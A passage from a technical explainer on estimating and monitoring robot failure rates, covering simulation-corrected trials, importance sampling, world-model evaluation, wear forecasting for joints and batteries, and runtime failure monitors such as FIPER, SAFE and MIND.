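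All these tests show which policy is better, and the better one may still drop too many pipes.

### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator gets friction, lighting and contact slightly wrong, so its failure rate is biased by an unknown amount. A team can measure that bias by running some jobs both ways:

estimated rate = average over many simulated jobs + average of (real − simulated) over the paired jobs

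Suppose the pipe robot fails on 3% of 2,000 simulated jobs. The team also runs 60 other jobs both in reality, where 3 fail, and in simulation, where 1 fails. The correction is the difference, 2/60 or 3.3 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 6.3%. This is higher than the 5% failure rate from the real jobs alone because those 60 jobs were a little easier than average in simulation.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) combined real and simulated trials to evaluate a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and now had to handle other objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1. With 60 real objects, the 90% interval for the average score was 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16. Narrowing it that much without simulation would have taken about a third more real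 trials.

This is a modest gain for the work of building a simulator, and sometimes there is no gain. In another test, with a policy that did well from all three starting positions, simulated scores had almost no correlation with real ones (−0.05), and the extra simulations did not narrow the interval. The method at least guards against false precision, because if the simulator is poor, the interval stays wide however many simulated jobs the team adds.

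### Looking for rare failures on purpose

When failures are rare, most trials succeed and add little information. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated four-legged robot that failed on about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs on ordinary terrain. At that rate, it would take about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

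Importance sampling tests difficult situations more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Each failure counts with a weight W, the probability of the situation in real work divided by its probability in the test:

estimated rate = (1/N) × the sum of W over all failed trials

If heavy pipes make up 2% of the robot's work but 40% of its trials, each failure with a heavy pipe counts as one-twentieth of a failure. This weighting lets the team learn a lot about heavy pipes without overestimating how often they cause failures in the robot's work.

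He et al. trained a small network to predict which situations were risky and used it to choose the trials. In 50 weighted trials of a real robot arm putting a banana on a plate, they estimated a failure rate of 11.15%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. But a few heavily weighted trials dominated the estimate, reducing the effective sample size to about 12. When so few trials dominate, resampling can easily give an interval that is too narrow.

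The bigger danger is that the sampler will seldom try some kinds of failure. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that importance sampling can miss less likely kinds of failure altogether, which biases the estimate. For example, a sampler that has learned to look for heavy pipes might never test a case where a worker is half hidden behind a light one. The team can check for such gaps by making sure that each hazard identified by FMEA and STPA gets some trials.

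### Testing inside a world model

A conventional simulator needs someone to build every object and set its weight and friction. A world model learns from video to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each movement. The robot's policy chooses a movement based on the predicted images, and the world model then predicts the next ones. A person or another program judges whether the resulting video shows a success. Engineers can use these simulated runs to replace some of the physical trials before deployment, and they can also use world models to monitor robots during operation.

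*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, compares a world model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a policy on five tabletop tasks. The world model ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the simulation.

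Researchers can also use world models to test scenes that would be too dangerous to set up. In one predicted video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and drove its gripper into contact with a person's hand. The researchers repeated the scene with props and saw the same behaviour. For the pipe room, discovering one such failure may be more useful than knowing a precise failure rate.

Newer world models give closer estimates of success rates. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies from the same 300 starting states in a world model and in a conventional simulator. The success rates differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. For an older world model, the average difference was 8.3 points, and it underestimated the best policy's success rate by 18.3 points. But if a robot fails on 5% of jobs, an error of 2.8 points is more than half the failure rate the team is trying to estimate,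 and the error could be larger when compared with a real robot.

Overestimating how well a policy works is more dangerous than underestimating it, because someone could get hurt rather than just lose time. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies, and suggests this is because a model trained mostly on successful demonstrations has few examples of failure in its training data. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model showed failed grasps as completed ones. Further training on altered movements cut the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, again measured against a simulator.

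*MiraBench* (2026) tested this optimism by changing scenes so that the task should fail. One world model still predicted success in 60% of its clips, another in 38%, and a third in none. Each model had only about 30 clips, but the differences are too large to be due to chance alone. In an example from *WorldFailBench* (2026), a model kept predicting success after someone had moved the basket the robot was aiming for.

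Realistic video is poor evidence that a world model will avoid such mistakes. Ma and colleagues compared seven models and found that the best evaluators followed the robot's actions faithfully over long runs, whether or not their images were the most realistic. A team could reasonably use a world model to discard weak policies and find dangerous scenes, but it would still need paired real trials to correct the bias in the estimated failure rate.

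### Predicting which changes will break the policy

Before running those real trials, the team would like to know where the policy is weakest. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict this without running the robot in the changed scenes. The method uses an image editor to change the lighting, add a bystander or recolour the table in photographs from ordinary trials. It then measures how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image lies from those of familiar images.

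The method converts distance into a predicted success rate by setting a threshold on ordinary images. If the policy normally fails 35% of the time, the threshold is the distance that 35% of ordinary images exceed. If 80% of the images with a recoloured table exceed that threshold, the predicted success rate with the recoloured table is 20%.

They checked the predictions against more than 500 real trials under 12 changed conditions. The predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The most damaging changes were not always obvious. Changing the table height cut one policy's success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference.

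With an error of 19 points, the method can't be used to estimate a 5% failure rate, but it is good enough for deciding where to test. It also helps with repairs. When the researchers collected new training data in the three conditions with the worst predictions, success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

### How a correct calculation gives the wrong rate

The intervals above account only for sampling error. The larger errors usually come from how people choose and count the trials.

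A developer who chooses which trials to report can produce a good record without lying. A robot that fails on 5% of jobs has a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row. If the developer runs five batches of 20 and shows only the best, there is an 89% chance that at least one is perfect. Choosing the best of several versions has a similar effect. Some of the rates reported by He and colleagues are the lowest from several rounds of training, chosen using the test results themselves, and so may be optimistic, as they acknowledge.

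A change of site can matter more than any of the statistics. Snyder and colleagues tested one policy on cleaning up a spill, and it succeeded in 80% of trials with the white towel and short blue mug familiar from training, but in 28% with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. Sixty trials in a bright workshop are similarly weak evidence of how a robot will perform in a contaminated room with different lighting and corroded pipes, unless the trials include those conditions.

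Two honest testers can also get different rates from the same recordings. One might count a job as a success if the pipe ends up in the right container, while the other might also require that it never touched the floor. Testers have to decide, too, whether a job counts as a failure if the supervisor nudged the arm free halfway through.

Retries hide even more failures. Suppose the robot gets two attempts at each job, and the team records a failure only if both fail. If the attempts are independent, a 5% failure rate per job means that about 22% of attempts fail (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). A worker near the arm is exposed to every dropped pipe, including those the robot picks up again, even though the production manager may care only whether the job gets done.

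The team can prevent much of this by writing down the rules before the first trial. It should have someone other than the developer draw the jobs at random from the operating conditions, define success and failure, count every attempt and every human intervention, and report every batch. Even then, the result applies only to the robot as it was during the trials. After a year of cutting pipe, the same policy will be controlling an arm with worn gripper pads and an older battery.

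## Forecasting when motors, joints, batteries and sensors will wear out

A part's remaining useful life is the time left before it can no longer do its job well enough. Engineers usually forecast it by reducing the sensor readings to a health indicator, a single number that changes steadily as the part wears, and then estimating when that number will reach a limit. With a good forecast, the pipe-cutting robot's team could change a worn joint while the arm is parked and empty; otherwise, someone might have to go in under a half-cut pipe after the joint has seized.

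### Turning readings into a health indicator

A joint with more friction needs more motor current to make the same movement, and it runs hotter. A damaged bearing vibrates. Worn gears develop slack, and *Domain Adaptation for Robot Predictive Maintenance Systems* (2018) explains that the motor has to take up this slack each time it reverses. The tip of the arm may then stop further from where the controller sent it. Vibration is the most commonly used signal, but *An Autoregressive-Based Motor Current Signature Analysis Approach for Fault Diagnosis* points out that motor current is cheaper to use because the controller already measures it.

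All these readings can change when nothing has worn. *Sensorless Payload Estimation in an Industrial Robot Using Internal Motor-Current Signals* lists load, path, speed, posture and temperature among the factors that affect a robot's motor current. If a joint draws 20% more current than last month, the joint may be worn, the load may be heavier or the room may be colder. The simplest remedy is to have the robot repeat one test movement with a fixed weight. Mohanty, Dekarske and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostic Framework for Robotic Manipulators Operating Under Dynamic Task Severities*, scheduled such a test after every 50 tasks and measured how far the arm's tip ended up from its target.

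Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud (2026), in *Geometric Attractor Monitoring*, built an indicator of joint health for car-factory robots from data recorded during their ordinary work. They took the difference between commanded and measured torque in each joint and plotted every three successive readings as a point in a three-dimensional grid. A healthy joint's points keep falling in the same cells. The indicator is the share of the latest 5,000 points that fall in cells where none fell while the joint was healthy. If someone reprograms the robot, even a healthy joint's points will fall in new cells, so engineers have to record a new baseline.

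A forecast also needs a limit at which the part counts as failed, and that limit depends on the task as well as the part. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, added friction to one joint at a time in a simulated arm controlled by a VLA. The tasks remained physically possible, but average success fell from 96.6% to 61.4%. With the same added friction, success was 87.9% when one joint near the gripper was affected and 9.6% when another joint was. A limit set at the point where the gear would break could therefore come far too late for some joints.

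### Three ways to forecast

The oldest approach uses the ages at which many similar units failed. Trinh, Cürüklü and Ekström model the time to failure of an autonomous system with an exponential distribution, in which the chance of surviving to age t is

R(t) = exp(−t/m)

where m is the mean time to failure. Under this model, a motor that has run for 9,000 hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. That is reasonable for sudden accidents, such as a falling pipe that cuts a cable, but not for wear. The Weibull model adds a second number, β:

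R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β)

Here η is the age by which 63% of units have failed, and a β above 1 means the failure rate rises with age. If η is 10,000 hours and β is 3, a new motor has a 0.1% chance of failing in its first 1,000 hours, while one that has survived 9,000 hours has a 24% chance of failing in the next 1,000. The exponential model with a mean of 10,000 hours gives 9.5% for both motors.

These models don't need sensors, but they need records from many units under similar conditions, including units still running. A team that counts only failed motors will underestimate how long motors last. The models are better at predicting how many spares a fleet will need than when a particular unit will break. *Optimal preventive maintenance scheduling for wind turbines under condition monitoring* (2021) describes a test on historical data, using a Weibull model adjusted for each gearbox's condition.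 In month 24, the calculated best plan was to replace one gearbox in month 41, but it broke in month 25.

Physical models start from the cause of the wear. A standard one, Archard's law, estimates the volume of material that a sliding surface loses:

V = kFs/H

F is the force pressing the surfaces together, s is the distance they slide, H is the hardness of the softer surface, and k is a constant that engineers measure for each combination of materials and lubricant. This approach can work before any unit has failed, but it requires a good value of k and a forecast of the robot's future work. In Mohanty and colleagues' simulations, an arm's predicted life shortened as the share of 5-kilogram loads rose and the share of 1-kilogram loads fell.

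Models that learn to predict remaining life from sensor readings need training data from units that failed. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) compares three well-known datasets, which contain complete histories for 100 simulated jet engines, 124 batteries and 6 bearings. The lifetimes of the batteries and the bearings had standard deviations of nearly half their means. Six bearings capture little of that variation, however many readings each one produced.

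### A forecast for one joint

Suppose the friction indicator for the pipe robot's shoulder joint has risen from 1.0 to 1.4 over 400 hours of work, and the limit is 1.8. The slope is 0.4/400, or 0.001 per hour, so a straight line gives

remaining life = (1.8 − 1.4)/0.001 = 400 hours

At eight hours' work a day, the joint reaches its limit on day 50. But the readings are noisy and the true slope could be higher or lower, so if the team books the service for day 50, there is about an even chance that the joint will pass the limit first. The date depends on how precisely the team knows the slope:

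| 95% range for the slope, per hour | Earliest | Central | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00075 to 0.00125 | Day 40 | Day 50 | Day 67 |
| 0.0005 to 0.0015 | Day 33 | Day 50 | Day 100 |

If the team accepts a 2.5% chance of being too late, it should service the joint on day 40 in the first case and day 33 in the second, although the central forecast is the same. More test movements would narrow the range and could let the team use the joint for another week before servicing it.

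*RUL-Aware RRT* (2026) treats an arm as lasting only as long as its weakest joint. If six joints were all at this stage and wore independently, a 2.5% risk for each would mean a 14% risk that at least one passed its limit before the service. That paper describes how to plan movements that spread wear more evenly across the joints. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) instead gives the controller an estimate of each joint's health, so that stronger joints can compensate for a weak one.

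Maintenance complicates the next forecast. Fresh grease might bring the shoulder's indicator back down to 1.1 without repairing the gear teeth, and the indicator may then rise at a different rate than before. Dong, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *Remaining Useful Life Prediction Method for Stochastic Degrading Devices Considering Predictive Maintenance* that researchers have paid little attention to this effect.

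### Evidence from real wear

Wear may not follow a straight line. In *Reliability Assessment of Harmonic Reducers*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five harmonic reducers, compact gears common in robot joints, for 8,000 hours and measured their efficiency every 1,000 hours. All five began to wear faster after about 6,000 hours. Another gear of the same type lasted 8,690 hours. A model that assumed steady average wear overestimated its life by 32%, or nearly 2,800 hours, while a model that switched to faster wear at 6,000 hours was off by 0.06%.

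The 32% error is a useful warning, but the 0.06% figure is much weaker evidence because none of the five gears reached the failure limit during the test, and the comparison appears to rest on a single other gear. The "predicted life" was also the time by which 99% of gears should have failed, which is odd to compare with one gear's life.

If the shoulder joint's indicator began rising twice as fast once it reached 1.5, the joint would run for another 100 hours at the old rate and then 150 at the new one, reaching its limit on day 31. That is before the earliest date in either row of the table, because those ranges allow for uncertainty about the slope but not for a change in slope along the way.

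Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues also used data on real wear, from 21 robots over up to three years. Only five of the robots failed. The indicator generally rose before those failures, with an average rank correlation with time of 0.61, where an indicator that always rose would score 1. But its value at the moment of failure varied considerably between robots, so using one limit for the whole fleet would mean servicing some joints too early and others too late. They did not forecast remaining life, so they report no prediction error in hours or days.

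More data are available from vehicles. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) used records from 33,641 Scania trucks, including real failures of one engine component. In the test set, its best model flagged 51 of the 60 trucks closest to failure, but it also flagged 2,928 of 4,903 healthy trucks as equally urgent. The scoring rule encouraged this because the penalty was up to 500 points for a missed failure and at most 10 for a false alarm. A truck company might accept that many needless inspections, but each inspection of a robot in a contaminated room would expose somebody to radiation.

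Many other robot studies rely on staged faults. *FactoryNet* (2026) describes weights bolted to a robot's arm and a gripper disabled in software. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses 170 data points from a four-legged robot, some recorded with a damaged limb. In *Ensemble-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning with Operational Grouping for Intelligent Sensory Systems* (2025), Mallick, Shim and colleagues created faults by increasing the damping in a simulated arm fivefold. Such data can help a program recognise an existing fault, but they don't include the months of gradual wear that a forecast has to extrapolate.

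Even in simulation, early forecasts are poor. Mohanty and colleagues simulated two fleets of 25 robot arms because real failure tests would have cost too much. For one fleet, the average error in predicted lifetime was 40.5% when an arm had used 30% of its life and 2.9% when it had used 90%. A team could therefore use such forecasts more safely to schedule service for the next month than to set a budget for the next year.

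### Batteries

The usual health indicator for a battery is the charge it can hold as a percentage of what it held when new, and the usual end-of-life threshold is 80%. *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) acknowledges that this indicator leaves out the power a battery can deliver. A robot battery at 85% may be above the threshold but still unable to supply the current for a heavy lift. One bad cell can also limit the whole pack.

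The forecast for a battery depends on how people use it. *Robust Optimal Task Planning to Maximize Battery Life* (2025) lists fast charging, deep discharge, heat and sitting idle at high charge as causes of ageing. In *Fleet-Level Battery-Health-Aware Scheduling for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), a schedule that accounted for these effects reduced a fleet's modelled battery wear to 0.098, from 0.214 under simple rules for charging and assigning work. Robots in a situation like the pipe room's have less freedom, because they may have to finish a job before returning to the charger.

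### Radiation, dust, salt water and space

Hazardous sites provide few examples of robot failure to learn from. Mitchell (2024) reports in *Symbiotic Multi-Robot Fleets for Scalable Resilient Cyber Physical Systems* that operators of energy sites mostly use robots for short trials in controlled settings, with a team of engineers present. These trials are probably too short to wear out a joint. Forecasts from cleaner places may not apply, because grit can make gears wear much faster. *Modeling Vehicle Dust Extraction Impeller Degradation Using TOPSIS-Selected Optimal Degradation Trajectory* reports tests of how dust affects vehicle fan blades, using 48 blades at six dust concentrations and two speeds. Failures in salt water can be even harder to predict, because a motor that has given normal readings for months may flood within hours if a seal fails.

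The sensors also degrade. Radiation can make a current sensor drift upwards, so that a healthy joint appears worn, or downwards, which hides real wear. The team can check for drift by comparing different kinds of measurement. If friction has risen, the motor should also run hotter and the arm may become less accurate, but if only the current reading has changed, the sensor is more likely to be at fault. A second sensor of the same type is a weaker check because radiation may affect both in the same way.

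In *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a faulty sensor as a separate diagnosis in simulated tests of a motor-driven hinge. One of their models scored 0.868 out of 1 across four judgements, including the type of fault and the range of remaining life. Its score fell to 0.752 with noisier sensors.

Repairs expose people to the hazard, so the team should consider both the workers and the machine when choosing a service date. Suppose a planned joint change exposes the workers to 1 millisievert of radiation, freeing a seized arm exposes them to 10, and the joint seizes at its limit. With the narrower range in the table, a service booked for day 40 has an expected dose of about 1.2 millisieverts (0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 10). Waiting until day 50 raises that to 5.5. Servicing the joint every couple of weeks would avoid nearly all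 the breakdowns, but the dose from the extra visits would soon add up to more.

A forecast also has to come early enough for the replacement part to arrive. A 40-day warning is of limited use if a new joint takes 60 days to deliver. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) describes scarce spare parts and long repairs as persistent obstacles in research on humanoid robots. In space, delivery may be impossible, and an astronaut may have to make the repair. In *Autonomous robots in space*, Fallah and Farcas (2021) propose software that compares a spacecraft's readings with the manufacturer's longevity data and guides the crew through repairs. They warn, however, that too many false alarms could make the crew less responsive to real ones.

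### Why a healthy machine can still fail

A wear forecast covers only the parts that are measured. *FactoryNet* includes screwdriving attempts that fail because of a missing screw or a damaged thread, even though the robot's joints are sound. A trained policy can also choose the wrong movement, so the pipe robot could close its gripper ten centimetres from the pipe even with new motors, a full battery and a friction indicator of 1.0.

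## Watching a trained policy for signs of failure while it works

A trained policy usually outputs only movements, so a monitor has to infer from indirect signs whether an attempt is failing. At each step, the monitor computes a failure score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Most of the systems below set this threshold by conformal prediction from successful rollouts. The systems differ mainly in what they compute the score from: camera images, planned movements, the policy's internal activations, or the output of a second model that tracks the robot's progress.

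Researchers often report a monitor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag. A monitor that always raises an alarm, or never does, scores 50%.

### Unfamiliar scenes

A policy is more likely to fail when the scene is unlike its training data, so the simplest monitors measure how much the two differ. They usually compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that the policy's own image encoder uses to summarize each view. Comparing raw images works badly because a moving shadow changes thousands of pixels.

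Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested nine failure scores that need only successful rollouts, in a framework called FAIL-Detect. The most consistent score, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to turn embeddings from successful rollouts into random noise centred on zero. The network tends to turn an unfamiliar embedding into a vector Z far from zero, and the score is the squared length of Z, ‖Z‖². Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills, using the best score for each setting. A team that has to choose one score in advance would probably get lower accuracy.

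An unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure, though. When the towel started out crumpled or was a new colour, most scores raised many more false alarms, and some flagged nearly every success. The remedy was to collect successful rollouts in the new setting and reset the threshold. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures.

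Flagging a successful attempt may be fair when the arm moves jerkily, but it is hard to justify in every case. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested simulated robots on closing boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The robots succeeded in 41% of attempts, and three monitors based on embeddings flagged every successful attempt.

Such monitors can also miss a failure in a familiar scene. If the pipe and lighting match the training data but the policy closes the gripper ten centimetres short, the images look ordinary until the arm starts to rise without the pipe.

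### Inconsistent and uncertain movements

If a policy outputs movements in chunks, a monitor can also compare consecutive chunks where they overlap. Suppose the policy predicts the next 16 movements, the robot carries out 8, and the policy then predicts 16 more. The last 8 movements of the old chunk and the first 8 of the new one cover the same moments. If the old chunk would take the arm to the left of a hanging pipe and the new one would take it to the right, the arm may well hit the pipe.

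Agia and colleagues turned this into a score called STAC. Because the policy is partly random, comparing one old chunk with one new one would pick up chance differences. STAC therefore draws a large batch of chunks each time and measures the statistical distance D between the two batches where they overlap. It adds up the distances since the start of the attempt:

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

On the unfamiliar boxes, one version of STAC detected 99% of failures and raised no alarm on 93% of successes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* states the hypothesis behind the method, that large distances are associated with later failure. The hypothesis does not hold when a policy is consistently wrong, for example when it stalls or confidently puts an object in the wrong place. In simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, STAC detected 44% of them.

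Drawing many chunks also takes time. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for 256 chunks, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO. In 1.45 seconds, an arm moving at half a metre per second would travel more than 70 centimetres. Agia and colleagues, however, call the added time negligible because a graphics card can draw the chunks in parallel.

Large VLAs make sampling even more expensive, and disagreement among samples is ambiguous anyway, because there may be several good ways to do the job. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, keep the random input fixed and alter the model instead. They add small random changes to some of its weights to make four variants, and measure how much the movements from the original and the variants differ:

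u = average, over all movements in the chunk, of the variance across the five versions

If training has taught a policy what to do in a scene, slightly different versions of the model should predict similar actions, so the method treats disagreement between them as a sign of failure. It needs successful rollouts to set its threshold, but no failed ones, and it requires five predictions per decision. When objects in one group of simulated tasks were in new positions, the method scored failures higher than successes 96% of the time. In another group, it did so only 64% of the time, and action-chunk entropy, a score based on the spread of sampled movements, did worse than chance. Action-chunk entropy is one of the two parts of the next monitor.

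### FIPER: an alarm only when both signals are high

Unfamiliar scenes and uncertain movements each cause false alarms when used alone as signs of failure, so a monitor can require both before raising an alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents such a monitor, FIPER, which learns only from successful rollouts.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity by random network distillation. This uses two small networks that read the embedding of the current observation O. One of them, g, has random weights that never change, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for the same input. The other, f, learns to reproduce g's output on successful rollouts. The score is the gap between them:

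s_RND(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖

Because f has learned to predict g's output only on familiar observations, the gap between their outputs is small on those observations and tends to be large on unfamiliar ones.

FIPER measures uncertainty by action-chunk entropy. The policy generates B different chunks for the same observation, each with H future movements. For each future moment, FIPER sorts the B predicted positions of the arm's tip into bins and calculates the entropy E, which is low when the predictions gather in a few bins and high when they scatter. It then adds up the results:

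s_ACE = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_H, where E = −Σ p log p

and p is the share of predictions in each bin.

Entropy is a better warning sign than variance when a task can be done in more than one way. Suppose the pipe robot can grip a pipe from either side. If five of ten chunks put the gripper 20 centimetres to the left and five put it 20 centimetres to the right, the variance is large, but the entropy is only 1 bit because the predictions fill just two bins. If the ten predictions instead scatter over ten narrow bins within a few centimetres, the policy has no clear plan, and the entropy is 3.3 bits even though the variance is small.

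A single odd frame shouldn't stop the robot, so FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps:

η_O = sum of the last w_O values of s_RND
η_A = sum of the last w_A values of s_ACE

Römer and colleagues' method raises an alarm only if both scores exceed their thresholds at the same step (η_O > γ_O and η_A > γ_A), and the thresholds can change during the attempt. Each score covers a window of recent steps, as a compromise between using only the latest step and adding up scores from the start. With only the latest step, most successful attempts raised an alarm. Alarms came much later when scores were added up from the start, as STAC does, mainly because failed attempts last longer and so collect higher totals.

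Across three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, against 69% for the best earlier method. It ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. FIPER caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. At those rates, it would raise about nine correct alarms and more than sixty false ones over the pipe robot's 200 jobs.

Those results use a type of threshold that doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms. With a threshold that does guarantee one, FIPER flagged 16% of successes but caught only 72% of failures, and its alarms came later. The researchers also chose the window lengths and the threshold type based on their results on these same five tasks. They did this for every method they compared, so the ranking may be fair, but the percentages are probably a little high.

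Requiring both signals clearly helped. When either one was enough to raise an alarm, with the same thresholds, the monitor caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes. However, requiring both means the monitor can miss a bad movement in a familiar scene. If the pipe robot hesitates over an ordinary pipe, η_A may be high while η_O stays low, and no alarm sounds.

### Reading the policy's activations

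A policy's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, reflect both the scene and the movement it is about to output. *SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that reads these activations from the last layer of a VLA. When a VLA attempted ten simulated tasks, the activations from failed attempts fell in the same region whatever the task was. In one example, the activations moved into that region after the robot dropped a pot. A monitor that learns this region might therefore recognise failures in tasks it was not trained on.

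SAFE condenses the last-layer activations at step t into a vector eₜ and feeds it to a network g of only one or two layers. In the simpler version, the failure score is a running total:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

The function σ squeezes each output into the range 0 to 1, so the total lies between 0 and t. To train g, the researchers label each rollout y = 1 if it failed and y = 0 if it succeeded, and minimise

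L = Σ [ y (t − sₜ) + (1 − y) sₜ ]

over all steps of all rollouts. This pushes the score towards t in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones. Another version uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, and outputs sₜ = σ(LSTM(e₁, …, eₜ)). Either version adds less than a millisecond per step, because the VLA has already computed the activations.

The main measure in the test is ROC-AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of failures a monitor catches against the share of successes that trigger false alarms, at every possible threshold. ROC-AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and three successes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in five of the six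 possible pairs, and ROC-AUC is 83%.

ROC-AUC lets researchers compare scores without choosing a threshold, but as *SAFE* computes it, it doesn't measure lead time. *SAFE* uses the highest score in the whole rollout, so a jump in the last second counts as much as one in the first.

The simpler version of SAFE averaged 78.0% on tasks it had not seen in training, across four combinations of VLA and simulated benchmark. The best baseline, which compares distances to stored activations from successes and failures, averaged 73.9%. Most of that lead comes from SimplerEnv, where SAFE scored 84.8% and the baseline 71.3%. Without SimplerEnv, the averages are 75.7% and 74.8%. Methods that sample ten chunks per step did better than SAFE in two of the four combinations, but they slow the VLAs down by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

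A separate test used a real arm and 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. The researchers repeatedly held out three tasks and trained on the other ten. The simpler version of SAFE again performed best, while the LSTM version did about as well as the best baseline. This supports the idea that failures in different tasks have something in common, at least for one arm and one VLA.

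*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises the way SAFE learns. If the robot carries a pipe perfectly for twenty seconds and then drops it, SAFE's training labels all twenty seconds as failure. The paper's monitor, Hide-and-Seek, learns from two rules instead, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. The highest score in a failed rollout should exceed the highest score in a successful one by a set margin, and within a failed rollout, scores after the sharpest rise should on average be higher than those before it.

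On a real arm, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy on unseen tasks was 91% with cubes and 97% with kitchen objects, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE. On cube tasks that both had seen in training, SAFE did slightly better, with 99% to Hide-and-Seek's 97%. The advantage of more careful labelling therefore seems to be better accuracy on new tasks.

### Naming what lies behind an alarm

The supervisor can't tell from a score of 0.8 whether the robot has misjudged the pipe's position or is about to close its gripper too early. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* introduces MIND, a method meant to distinguish such failures by breaking the activations into parts that people can name.

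It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation vector x from a large dictionary of directions u₁, u₂, and so on:

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector. Training penalises the size of the weights α, so nearly all of them are zero at any moment. For OpenVLA, about 50 of 16,384 were active at once. A feature gets a name such as "gripper about to close" only if that description is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active. The name must also hold on recordings that weren't used to choose it.

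The monitor records how long each named feature has been active and how often it switches on and off. It combines these numbers z into a weighted sum, s = w₀ + Σ wⱼzⱼ, so the difference from a normal score splits exactly into contributions:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

where the bars mark averages over successful attempts. If "gripper about to close" is active while "gripper near the pipe" is not, those features may account for most of the rise, and a language model then describes the problem as closing too early.

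The researchers also tested whether the features influence the robot. In simulation with OpenVLA, holding one feature at a high value made the arm move in the named direction for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. With another VLA, π₀.₅, the features they tested moved the arm the opposite way. A feature's name can therefore reliably describe what is happening without showing how to correct it.

The stove results in the first section (8 of 11 failures caught, 1 false alarm in 8 successes) came from one version of MIND on a real robot. Its ROC-AUC was 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00. Catching 8 of 11 failures is consistent with a long-run catch rate anywhere from 39% to 94%. This version was the best of several that the researchers had specified in advance. Their main version scored 0.70, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.95, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Results in simulation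 were much stronger, with 99% of failures caught and 3% false alarms in one case, which suggests that the method works when a recording shows plenty of the failure. The robot recordings showed less because the operator cut failed attempts short.

The explanations are less reliable than the alarms. The language model correctly identified the kind of failure in 3 of the 8 stove failures that the researchers could check, and in 15 of 48 simulated failures with OpenVLA. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well. A supervisor could use the explanations to decide which part of the recording to watch first, but not to decide what to repair.

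### Watching the robot with a second model

A monitor that reads activations needs access to the policy's internals, which the supplier may not allow. A world model needs only the robot's sensor readings and the commands sent to its motors. If it has learned what normal work looks like, it should predict the next moment well when the job is going normally and badly when something is wrong.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a small world model on normal runs of a two-armed robot that handled cables in a data centre. The model predicts compressed versions of the next camera images, and gives a mean and a standard deviation σ for each number in them. This provides two possible failure scores:

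prediction error = average of (predicted − actual)²
uncertainty = average of σ

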